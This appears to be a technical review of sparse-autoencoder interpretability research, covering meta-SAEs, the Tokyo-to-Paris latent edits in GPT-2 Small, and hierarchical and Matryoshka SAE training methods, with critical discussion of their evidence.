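Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training SAEs on the same residual stream with every combination of several sizes and several values of k, using several seeds for each. They could also train L1 SAEs with matching L0, then run both stitching and the persistence tests on all of the SAEs. If larger dictionaries recover atoms, then at a high, fixed k, a growing share of the swaps between neighbouring sizes should exchange one latent for one latent as size increases. The novel latents should mostly be rare, and parent latents such as "starts with S" should remain. If larger dictionaries mainly build compounds, latents linked to several latents in a smaller dictionary should become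 more common with size, even at a high k.

A second test would be to change the training text. A latent for a compound is useful only if its parts often occur together, while a latent for an atom is useful in many combinations. Researchers could build two training sets in which "blue" and "square" are equally common, but occur together often in the first set and rarely in the second. A "blue square" latent should appear mainly in SAEs trained on the first set, and separate latents for "blue" and "square" should appear in SAEs trained on either set. Peng and colleagues compared collections that differ in many other ways, and used only one dictionary size. Training SAEs of several sizes on controlled text would show whether the latents that survive the change of text are those that small dictionaries learn or those that appear only in large ones.

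## Decomposing decoder directions with a second autoencoder

Much of Leask and colleagues' argument that latents are compounds relies on a second autoencoder, the meta-SAE. If a "blue square" latent combines "blue" and "square", its decoder direction should be close to the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. The same "blue" direction should recur in "blue circle", and the same "square" direction in "red square". A meta-SAE searches a whole dictionary for directions that recur in this way. Six of the paper's eight authors had introduced the method in August 2024, in the forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* by Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and colleagues.

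### From decoder directions to meta-latents

The first step is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model's activations. The researchers then put the text and the language model aside and treat the SAE's decoder directions as a new data set, in which each direction is one data point. A second SAE learns to reconstruct them:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, and $b$ is the meta-SAE's decoder bias. The meta-latents' activations $a_{ij}$ are nearly all zero.

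In the example with three colours and three shapes, the data set would consist of nine directions, one per coloured shape. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, could reconstruct all nine exactly. "Blue square" would be 0.71 × blue + 0.71 × square.

The real data set came from the 49,152-latent SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one of those that Leask and colleagues used for stitching. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses BatchTopK with k = 4, so about four are active per direction on average. Each meta-latent is active on about 85 directions on average. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could simply copy the dictionary, but this one has only one meta-latent for every 21 latents, so each meta-latent has to be useful for many latents.

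The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5%, so the decoder directions have a lot in common. A fairer baseline would be a meta-SAE trained on 49,152 random vectors, which would explain more than 5% because it could adapt its directions to those vectors.

A data set of 49,152 points is tiny for an SAE, so training has to go over it many times, about 667 in the forum post and 2,000 in the paper. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues chose the settings after limited experimentation, partly for how interpretable the results were, so it is a little less surprising that many of them are interpretable.

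Researchers need text again only to label the meta-latents. A meta-latent is active on ordinary latents rather than on tokens, so a researcher interprets it by asking what those latents have in common. Leask and colleagues automated this with the language model GPT-4o-mini, which first described each latent from passages that activate it, then described what all the latents that activate a given meta-latent share.

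### Einstein, Android and a meta-latent with no clear meaning

The best-known example is a latent that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein. Six meta-latents are active on its decoder direction:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
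| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

All six fit Einstein, although the meta-SAE was trained only on decoder directions. They are also rather coarse. Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics, not electricity, but the first two topics are rarer, and a dictionary of 2,304 entries is probably too small to include them.

If the six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, they account for 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction (0.31² + 0.30² and so on). The remainder then has length 0.79, more than twice the largest activation in the table.

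Other decompositions are less tidy. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The association with Californian cities makes sense because Google, which develops Android, is based in California, but it is not part of what an operating system is. A rugby latent decomposes partly into Ireland and words beginning with "R". A latent for democratic principles and social equality decomposes partly into personal development and phrases related to emotions. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues call these three examples "slightly cherry-picked", so typical decompositions are probably less clear.

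They also show two randomly chosen latents. One fires on "parted", as in "parted ways". Its largest meta-latent, at 0.35, covers words for ending or stopping. Another, at 0.27, covers "part", "portion" and "piece". This meta-latent has little to do with parting ways and may come from the word's spelling.

Some meta-latents have no obvious meaning. The most frequent one is active on 2% of the SAE's latents (nearly a thousand), about 12 times as many as the average meta-latent. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain poorly.

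Bussmann later wrote that many meta-latents concern spelling or sound, and connected this with absorption. These meta-latents have the best independent support, because Chanin and colleagues' experiments on "short" showed, without a meta-SAE, that the model uses the first-letter part of a latent. But those experiments covered one kind of feature in a different model, and nobody has tested the "German" or "prominent figures" parts of the Einstein latent in the same way.

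### Checking the decompositions

To test whether the meta-latents' descriptions fit the latents, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of all meta-latents active on one latent and had it choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

However, the test is easy because the four wrong options described random latents. A single meta-latent for science would be enough to pick Einstein over rugby, "parted" and Android. Choosing between Einstein, Edison and Newton would be much harder, and would test whether the meta-latents together describe the latent or only indicate its general topic. The test is also slightly circular, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description after reading the descriptions of its latents, including the one it later had to identify.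 This probably helped little on average, since each meta-latent has about 85 latents, but it could matter for meta-latents that are active on only a few.

#### Meta-latents and the latents of a smaller SAE

If large-SAE latents are combinations of simpler ones, the simpler ones might be those that a small SAE learns directly from activations. Leask and colleagues compared the meta-latents with the latents of ordinary SAEs and found that many meta-latents closely match a latent in the SAE with 3,072 latents. According to the forum post, many meta-latents have no match above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent SAE, even though the meta-SAE was trained on that SAE's decoder directions.

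Leask and colleagues then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from the ordinary SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents and retrained the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which they take as evidence that the latents of larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

The Einstein latent illustrates how similar the two decompositions are. Its closest latents in the 3,072-latent SAE include ones for science and scientists (cosine similarity 0.39), prominent figures (0.37), Germany or Germans (0.31) and astronomical terms (0.30), but also one for organisations such as Wikileaks and Airbnb (0.29). The closest latents in the 49,152-latent SAE itself are less useful as parts of a decomposition. For example, one fires on Edison, who resembles Einstein but is not a property of him.

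Meta-latents can have similar directions to the latents of the 3,072-latent SAE and still group the decomposed latents differently. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues built one network that connects two decomposed latents if they share a meta-latent, and another that connects them if both are close enough to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the threshold for closeness so that both networks had the same number of connections, but only 29% of the connections were the same. Part of the difference may come from the method, because a meta-SAE represents each latent with about four parts that work well together, while the second network counts every latent in the smaller SAE that passes the threshold.

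#### One latent for "talk" becomes seven

Meta-latents can also describe what changes when a latent splits. For this experiment, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained a new meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together, almost 196,000 in total. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, one latent fires on the word "talk" and has a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, seven latents replace it. The researchers list six of them, and all six keep the original meta-latent:

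| Latent in the larger SAE | Additional meta-latents |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" in phrases such as "let's talk about" | "Let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" in "talking point" or "talking head" | Verbs as participial adjectives; profane language |
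| "talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

Except for profane language, the additions are what one would expect if splitting adds grammar and context to a broad concept. On this reading, the larger SAE has combined "talking" with other existing features instead of dividing it into smaller pieces.

However, the training data favoured this outcome. A broad latent such as "talk" has close counterparts in SAEs of several sizes, so its direction appears in the data several times, and training a meta-SAE on that data strongly favours giving the direction its own meta-latent. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suspect that this largely explains the pattern. If the data had instead contained many copies of the narrower directions, the broad latent might have needed several meta-latents.

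### Editing Tokyo with parts of Paris

A decomposition is more convincing if its parts have separate effects on the model. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested this by trying to change some of GPT-2 Small's predictions about a city without changing the others. They took the task from RAVEL, a benchmark for editing individual facts, and looked at each city's country, language, continent and currency. GPT-2 Small is poor at generating these facts, so they compared the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

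The 49,152-latent SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When the researchers turned off the Tokyo latent and turned on the Paris latent, all four answers changed to those for Paris. They then used meta-latents to change only some of them. The two city latents decompose as follows:

| Meta-latent | Tokyo | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| City references | Yes | Yes |
| Names starting with T | Yes | No |
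| References to Japan | Yes | No |
| Suffixes of the form "-i*o" | Yes | No |
| "-us" substrings | No | Yes |
| French city names and regions | No | Yes |
| Features of Romance-language words, such as accents | No | Yes |
| Capital cities | No | Yes |

(Tokyo is also a capital, but its latent doesn't have that meta-latent.)

To build an edited Tokyo direction, they set some of Tokyo's meta-latents to zero, added some of Paris's and rescaled the result. In their main example, they removed "city references", "names starting with T" and "references to Japan", and added the meta-latent for Romance-language words. GPT-2 then favored French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and Asia.

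The next table gives the log probability of the Paris answer minus that of the Tokyo answer. A positive number means GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the Paris answer.

| | Unmodified | Whole latent swapped | Meta-latent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | −5.8 | +9.3 | −1.0 |
| Language | −6.8 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Continent | −2.4 | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Currency | −3.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |

The edit was less selective than the list of preferred answers suggests. Before the edit, GPT-2's probability for Japan was over 300 times its probability for France. Afterwards, the ratio was less than three, so the preferred country barely stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that some of the results are marginal.

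It is also unclear why the country stayed the same. The edit removed the meta-latent for Japan, and the only Tokyo meta-latent left was the one for "-i*o" suffixes. The information about Japan must therefore have come from somewhere else, perhaps from other latents or from what earlier layers had already passed on to later words. If so, the result isn't evidence that the Tokyo latent has a separate geographical part that survived the edit.

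Replacing the same three Tokyo meta-latents with the one for "-us" substrings changed the country to France, along with the language and currency. This result is even harder to explain than the previous one. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues consider whether the sound might identify Paris among major capitals, but find this explanation unsatisfactory, especially since the edited direction lacked the meta-latent for cities.

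One possibility is that the label describes only part of what the meta-latent's direction contains. This can happen even in an exact decomposition. Take the nine coloured shapes, add any vector $v$ to all three colour directions, and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every coloured shape stays the same, because

$$(\text{blue} + v) + (\text{square} - v) = \text{blue} + \text{square}.$$

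The meta-latents would still be active on the right latents and get the right labels. But adding the "blue" meta-latent without a shape would also add $v$. Similarly, the "-us" direction might contain something French that other meta-latents usually offset, though nobody has checked this.

The evidence is slight. The researchers chose three cities (Paris, Tokyo and Cairo) whose names and attributes are single tokens, and every edit they report replaces some or all of Tokyo's attributes with those of Paris. They found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. Eight meta-latents allow 256 combinations, so it isn't surprising that some changed two attributes and left the other two alone. Of the 15 possible sets of changes to the four attributes, they achieved four: currency alone, currency and language, those two plus country, and all four. They did not measure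 how the edits affected the model's general performance.

### From shared directions to "not atomic"

This evidence shows that latents are not atomic only if a direction shared by several latents is a simpler feature contained in each of them. That assumption is easy to accept for "blue" and "square", which together make up all of "blue square", but harder to accept when the shared directions leave much of the latent unexplained.

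On average, the meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", but leave open whether the remainder is unique to Einstein or would decompose further. If it is unique, the Einstein latent has an indivisible core to which "German" and "scientist" are added, but if it decomposes into more shared parts, the latent may be only a combination of them. Raising k might help to distinguish these cases, as long as the added meta-latents were also interpretable, because some of the remainder will always fit some direction by chance.

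#### Would ideal latents decompose too?

A commenter on the forum post objected that a smaller, lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal SAE if it could leave out rare properties with little loss. One of the post's authors replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was not sure that such an SAE is possible or even desirable.

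The disagreement is about whether basic features can have similar directions. Suppose the seven days of the week have directions of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every two. A single meta-latent along their average explains 57% of each day's squared length, slightly more than the GPT-2 meta-SAE explains with four meta-latents. The model might build Monday from a "weekday" feature and something specific to Monday, or it might have seven basic features that are close together because it uses them in similar ways. A meta-SAE can't distinguish these cases because the decoder directions are identical in both. Bricken and colleagues' early conjecture, in which true features form tight clusters, also predicts that a meta-SAE will find shared directions.

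The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues requires that $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for sparse $v$, where the columns of $A$ are the atoms. This condition would fail if one atom were exactly the sum of a few others, because $Av$ would then be 0 for some nonzero sparse $v$. Suppose instead that four orthogonal meta-latents explain 55% of a latent. Let $v$ have a 1 for the latent and minus the activation for each meta-latent. Then $Av$ is the unexplained remainder, with squared length about 0.45, and the squared length of $v$ is about 1.55. This $v$ satisfies the condition with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the decomposition alone doesn't rule out that the latent and its four meta-latents are all atoms.

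Similar directions may also reflect real structure in the data. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains SAEs to resist such decomposition but notes that "Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary element" and that pushing directions apart too strongly can damage that structure.

#### What the training data emphasise

Another commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE gives every decoder direction the same weight, however often its latent fires. Suppose one latent fires on 1% of tokens and a hundred others each fire on one token in a million. The single latent matters far more than the others in training an ordinary SAE, but the hundred together get a hundred times its weight in training the meta-SAE. A meta-SAE should therefore have coarser latents for common concepts and finer ones for rare concepts than an ordinary SAE of the same size. The commenter suggested sampling each direction in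 proportion to its latent's average activation, which would reduce the difference.

One author found this plausible but had not tested it, and added that training also pushes a meta-SAE to learn features that split a lot, because they help reconstruct many directions. Meta-latents therefore depend partly on how the first SAE divided its dictionary. If a topic has a hundred latents because of feature splitting, it will probably get meta-latents of its own, even if it is not very important in the language model.

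The amount of structure that decoder directions share also depends on the type of SAE, so it is not a fixed property of the language model's features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE, but only 42% for the corresponding Matryoshka SAE.

#### Is a second autoencoder necessary?

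Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues think that sparse regression might give similar results to a meta-SAE, and that meta-SAEs may be unnecessary where a smaller SAE is already available. For each latent in the large SAE, the regression would find a few latents in the smaller SAE whose directions add up to roughly the same vector. But a meta-SAE takes less compute to train than a small SAE and gives more control over the number of parts. A co-author said in the comments that the interesting result was that latents are not atomic, which other methods would probably also show.

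If several methods find the same parts, those parts are less likely to be an artefact of the meta-SAE. But this agreement would not resolve the ambiguity about weekdays, because every method that works on directions alone has the same problem. It also would not settle whether the small SAE's latents are the simpler ones, since Peng and colleagues decompose small-SAE latents into those of a larger SAE.

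Decomposing a direction also does not show how the model uses it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the general point that a linear decoder does not establish that the effects of latents add up, because later layers can make them reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. So even if the Einstein direction were exactly the sum of its six parts, the model might not treat Einstein as a German, a scientist and a celebrity at once. Of the meta-SAE experiments, only the city edits address this, and they are too few and too inconsistent to settle it.

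The forum post claims less than its title might suggest. The researchers think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than SAE latents, but would not be surprised if they were only about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. SAEs may learn common combinations of features, and meta-SAEs may learn common combinations of those combinations. The researchers also don't expect a stack of meta-SAEs, each trained on the one below, to produce ever more atomic units. Their results come from one small model, and they describe their work on larger SAEs for Gemma as exploratory.

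### Parts, categories and associations

Even where a decomposition is accurate, "part" may be the wrong word for a meta-latent, because the examples contain at least three different relations. "Red" is part of "red triangle", because something that isn't red can't be a red triangle. "Sports activities" is a category that includes rugby. Text about rugby often mentions Ireland, and vice versa, though Ireland is neither a part of rugby nor a category that includes it. "Words starting with a capital E" describes how Einstein's name is written rather than Einstein himself.

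Only the first relation clearly makes the latent less basic than its meta-latents. A category can be more abstract than its members without being simpler. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues similarly compare Einstein with "man". Einstein is arguably the more fine-grained concept, and may be more appropriate in some contexts. When a latent and a meta-latent are only associated, there may be no answer to which is more basic. One could describe Ireland partly in terms of rugby as easily as the reverse.

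To explain the difference, they borrow two models of conceptual structure from Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. In the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts, as "red triangle" has "red" and "triangle". In the inferential model, a concept is complex because it has a special relation to other concepts, usually a disposition to infer one from another. The philosophy index PhilPapers, in *Inferential theories of concepts*, gives the example of "water", which such theories identify by its relations to concepts such as "clear", "drinkable" and "liquid".

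Under the containment model, it makes sense to ask whether one latent is more atomic than another, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues are sympathetic to this model when they make such comparisons. Under the inferential model, latents and meta-latents would be points in a network whose relations can be circular. "Einstein" would lead to "physics" and "physics" back to "Einstein", and there would be no bottom level. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues don't commit to either model.

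A meta-SAE can't show whether "German" is a part of the Einstein latent or only reflects that Einstein and Germany tend to appear in the same texts. It always describes a large set of latents in terms of a smaller set of meta-latents, whether the relations between them form a hierarchy or a circle. Interventions on the model could provide better evidence. If "German" is a part of the Einstein latent, removing that direction should make the model worse at questions about Einstein's nationality and language, but not at questions about physics. Removing it from latents for other Germans should have the same effect. If the direction only reflects co-occurrence, removing it might change which nearby words the model predicts but leave its answers about Einstein's nationality intact.

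Bussmann suggests either finding methods that produce more atomic features or understanding more fully what SAEs learn at different levels of abstraction. For the first, he proposed training an SAE and a meta-SAE against each other, so that the SAE would avoid directions that the meta-SAE can easily decompose. In his example, this might remove the "starts with L" part from the direction for "lion" and let a separate "starts with L" latent fire instead, though the SAE might then be less sparse or reconstruct its input less accurately.

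## Building hierarchy into the training of autoencoders

Bussmann proposed training an SAE and a meta-SAE against each other, and in April 2026 Levinson published a working version that aims for latents whose directions have little in common. Two months later, in *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same pair of networks jointly, but with the opposite aim of making related latents share directions so that they fall into categories.

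### One error, pushed up or down

Both methods use the error that the meta-SAE makes when it reconstructs a decoder direction. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ is its reconstruction, this error is

$$e_i = \|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2.$$

Levinson adds a penalty to the SAE's usual loss that is largest when the error is small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{e_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

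Here $n$ is the number of latents, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it fades as the error grows. Zhao and colleagues add the error itself, along with a sparsity term $S$ for the meta-latents' activations $a_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(e_i + \mu\,S(a_i)\big).$$

For a direction of length one, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the sparsity term left out, the two penalties are:

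| Share of the direction that the meta-SAE explains | Error | Levinson's penalty | SAE++ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| None | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |

Both methods train the meta-SAE to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder directions with less error, but Levinson trains the first SAE to raise that error, while SAE++ trains it to lower it. Levinson keeps the meta-SAE fixed for ten steps while the SAE's directions move away from their reconstructions, then trains the meta-SAE for five steps. SAE++ trains both networks together. If an SAE had latents for Einstein and Newton that shared a "scientist" direction, Levinson's penalty would push both latents away from that direction, and the SAE++ penalty would pull both towards it.

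The aims differ because the intended uses differ. Levinson is thinking of people who steer a model by amplifying a latent. If the latent mixes two concepts, amplifying it to strengthen one also strengthens the other. Zhao and colleagues want to organise a large dictionary, for example by placing "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle".

### Does the penalty make latents more atomic?

Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 large, using 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The main measure is the average absolute correlation (phi coefficient) between the on-off patterns of two latents, taken over all 209 million pairs. In the best of nine settings, this average was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary SAE, and the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

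The 7.5% improvement is relative to a single ordinary SAE, whose average was 2.27 × 10⁻³. Levinson also trained four independent ordinary SAEs, which averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³ with a spread of only about 0.01 × 10⁻³. The paper cites this small spread as evidence that the improvement isn't noise. But the small spread also means that the comparison SAE was far from typical, unless Levinson measured the four others differently. The jointly trained SAE averaged about 2.10 × 10⁻³, only about 2% below the four. The other eight settings would all have higher averages than the four.

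That 2% may still be a real effect, since it is several times the spread between runs. However, Levinson chose the best setting using the same measure, and the effect doesn't grow steadily with the penalty. At the highest penalty strength, latents fired together 2.6 to 3.8% *more* than in the comparison SAE.

Levinson's other evidence is an automated interpretability score. In this version of fuzzing, a language model reads a description of a latent and has to distinguish a real passage from one whose most active tokens have been replaced with random words. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The average rose from 0.230 in the ordinary SAE to 0.248, or 7.6%, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts. This comparison may have the same baseline problem.

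The examples are words with several senses. The ordinary SAE has one latent for "too", while the jointly trained SAE has one for "too hot" and another for "me too". One latent for "let" becomes three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. But the new latents aren't always easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

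These splits also address a different problem from the one that meta-SAEs revealed. A latent for "too" fires on either sense of the word, whereas a latent for "red triangle" fires only when both parts are present. Separating the senses makes latents less ambiguous but doesn't show that the SAE has fewer compounds. Training a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and measuring how much it explains would test this more directly, but Levinson doesn't report doing so.

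The results on Gemma 2 9B are weaker. Levinson trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 75 million tokens, too few for them to converge. The changes in co-occurrence were small and inconsistent. The setting that had worked best on GPT-2 large raised the interpretability score by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 latents, and none of the other five settings gave a clear gain. Levinson calls these results "directional".

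### Shared categories in models that process images

Zhao and colleagues applied SAE++ to three multimodal models, which take both images and text: Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. Their SAEs have 20,000 latents, six active at a time, and 10,000 meta-latents, two active at a time. Each latent belongs to the meta-latent most active on that latent's direction.

A group's coherence measures whether its latents make sense together. Each latent is described by the average of a separate vision model's vectors for the images that activate it, with more weight given to images that activate it strongly. The group's coherence is the average cosine similarity between these descriptions. SAE++ had the highest average coherence for all three models on all four image collections.

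Ordinary SAEs don't come with groups, so the researchers had to construct some for them. To make the comparison fairer, they also discarded every method's own groups and clustered all the dictionaries in the same way:

| Model and images | SAE++, own groups | Best other method | SAE++, same clustering | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.572 |
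| Qwen3-VL, COCO | 0.980 | 0.461 | 0.933 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 3, ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.687 | 0.722 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3, COCO | 0.891 | 0.702 | 0.852 | 0.787 |

The high scores may come from duplicated latents. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, the median group has a coherence of 0.9999, so its latents respond to almost the same images. Duplicates of a single latent would score this high, but latents for trucks and jeeps probably would not. Training can encourage duplicates because one meta-latent can then reconstruct several directions with no added penalty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalise duplicated concepts.

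Duplicate latents take up places in the dictionary that other features could use, which should eventually harm reconstruction. SAE++ reconstructs about as well as a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, but this is weak evidence that duplicates are harmless. Both leave only about 0.5% of the variance unexplained with six active latents, so using those places for other features may improve reconstruction very little.

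The researchers also tested an ordinary meta-SAE, which can't influence the first SAE. On Qwen3-VL and ImageNet, average coherence fell from 0.778 to 0.633, and the median fell from 0.9999 to 0.70. Some grouping is therefore present without the extra loss, but the near-perfect median coherence depends on that loss.

Zhao and colleagues used steering to test how meta-latents affect the model's output. For each of ten meta-latents, they set all the latents in its group to three times their typical activation, or to the negative of that value, while Qwen3-VL captioned images. Four language models judged whether the concept had appeared or disappeared.

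| | No steering | Random latent | Matching Matryoshka group | Best single latent | Whole SAE++ group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept inserted | 10.6% | 11.1% | 40.9% | 59.9% | 71.0% |
| Concept removed | 0% | 12.4% | 23.6% | 34.1% | 40.1% |

The groups clearly affect the captions, and captions rarely changed for 20 unrelated concepts. But the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs is biased towards SAE++, because all ten concepts came from SAE++ and the researchers then had to look for matching Matryoshka latents. The single latent is a better comparison, though it received a weaker push. If four latents point almost the same way, setting all four to a given value moves the activation about four times as far as setting one. Pushing the single latent equally far would show whether the group does anything more than push harder.

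### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, encourage general latents without a second autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* arranges the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionary sizes at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Big\|x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2.$$

An additional term, omitted here, revives dead latents. In the main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, $\mathcal{M}$ contains the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the later ones, as must the first 6,144, and so on. The early latents take part in all five reconstructions, so training favours early latents that are useful on many inputs.

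This penalizes absorption. Suppose "music" has the direction (1, 0), "jazz" adds (0, 1), and the smallest dictionary contains only the music latent. A jazz input is then (1, 1), which the small dictionary reconstructs as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If a later "jazz" latent absorbed the music direction, the music latent would not activate on this input. The full dictionary would still reconstruct the input exactly, but the small one would output (0, 0), and its squared error would rise to 2.

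On the first-letter test with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had a much lower absorption rate than a BatchTopK SAE (0.05 compared with 0.49). It also needed an average of one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

The same thing happens in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, a new latent fired on "Lily" and the general latent no longer did. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a general one that still fired on both.

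However, nesting can cause its own distortion. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to represent all the features, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with this limitation merge correlated features. If half of all music inputs were jazz, the best direction for a lone music latent would be tilted by 32 degrees towards jazz. If one in ten were jazz, the tilt would be 6 degrees. The larger dictionaries reduce the tilt because they can use a separate jazz latent, but they don't remove it.

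Zhao and colleagues also object that a meaningless direction among the early latents affects every larger dictionary that includes it. They prove this in a simplified linear setting. But when they count each faulty direction only once, they prove only that SAE++ does no worse.

#### What meta-SAEs find in a Matryoshka dictionary

If absorption copies a parent's direction into its children, preventing absorption should leave less shared structure for a meta-SAE to find. With full absorption, "jazz" might have the direction (1, 1, 0) and "opera" (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Without absorption, they would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

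*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that meta-SAEs explain 42% of the variance in Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK, in dictionaries of 36,864 latents. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant.

The 55% isn't comparable to the same figure in the original meta-SAE experiment on GPT-2, because the meta-SAE here has a quarter as many latents as the SAE. It could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions, even if the directions had nothing in common. The GPT-2 meta-SAE could explain only about 5% this way. The variance explained above the 25% baseline, which reflects shared structure, falls from 30 to 17 percentage points, a larger relative drop than in the raw figures. The remaining 17 points could come from compounds that nesting doesn't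 prevent or from features that really are similar.

### Children that fire only with their parent

A Matryoshka SAE has general and specific latents but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general ones. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build these links into the network. They start from a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement. For example, "corgi" is "dog" plus what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

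Their SAE has a top level of parent latents, each with a small SAE of its own for the children. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\Big(z_j d_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j x)\Big).$$

Each of the $k$ most active parents contributes $z_j d_j$ directly. $V_j$ projects the activation into a small subspace, $\text{SAE}_j$ selects one of 16 or 64 children there, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The loss also includes the reconstruction error from the parents alone, weighted by 0.1. Without this term, a parent might serve only to switch on its children and have no meaning of its own.

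This SAE was trained on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in several languages. One parent latent fires on marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi" and the Serbian "svadba", and has children for marriage, engagement and divorce. The SAE reconstructs activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE, but this alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy, since every active parent adds a second active latent.

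A child latent for corgis can't fire without its parent latent for dogs, so it can't absorb the parent. But this rule applies only between a parent and its own children, so if the top level also learned a separate latent for corgis, that latent could still fire in place of "dog". Muchane and colleagues add a penalty against overlap between top-level latents, which may make this less likely, though they aren't sure it has the intended effect.

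Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, tested a similar design on data with a known hierarchy. Their synthetic kitchen images contain ingredients such as apples, which come in several variants, such as red apples. They trained a model with labels only for broader concepts, then used the gated SAE to find finer concepts in its embeddings. A second model, trained on these finer concepts, detected ingredients with an average AUROC of 0.80 and variants with 0.79.

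Gated training can find two further levels of a real hierarchy. The scores leave out the concepts it missed, because Hill and colleagues evaluated only features that matched a known concept with an AUROC above 0.7. Their embeddings also come from a model trained to represent labelled concepts, which is an easier case than a language model.

### When is one latent the parent of another?

Researchers usually look for parents as Peng and colleagues did in ordinary SAEs, by finding a broader latent that almost always fires when a narrower one does. Cao and colleagues argue that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for one latent to be another's parent, and give examples from SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small.

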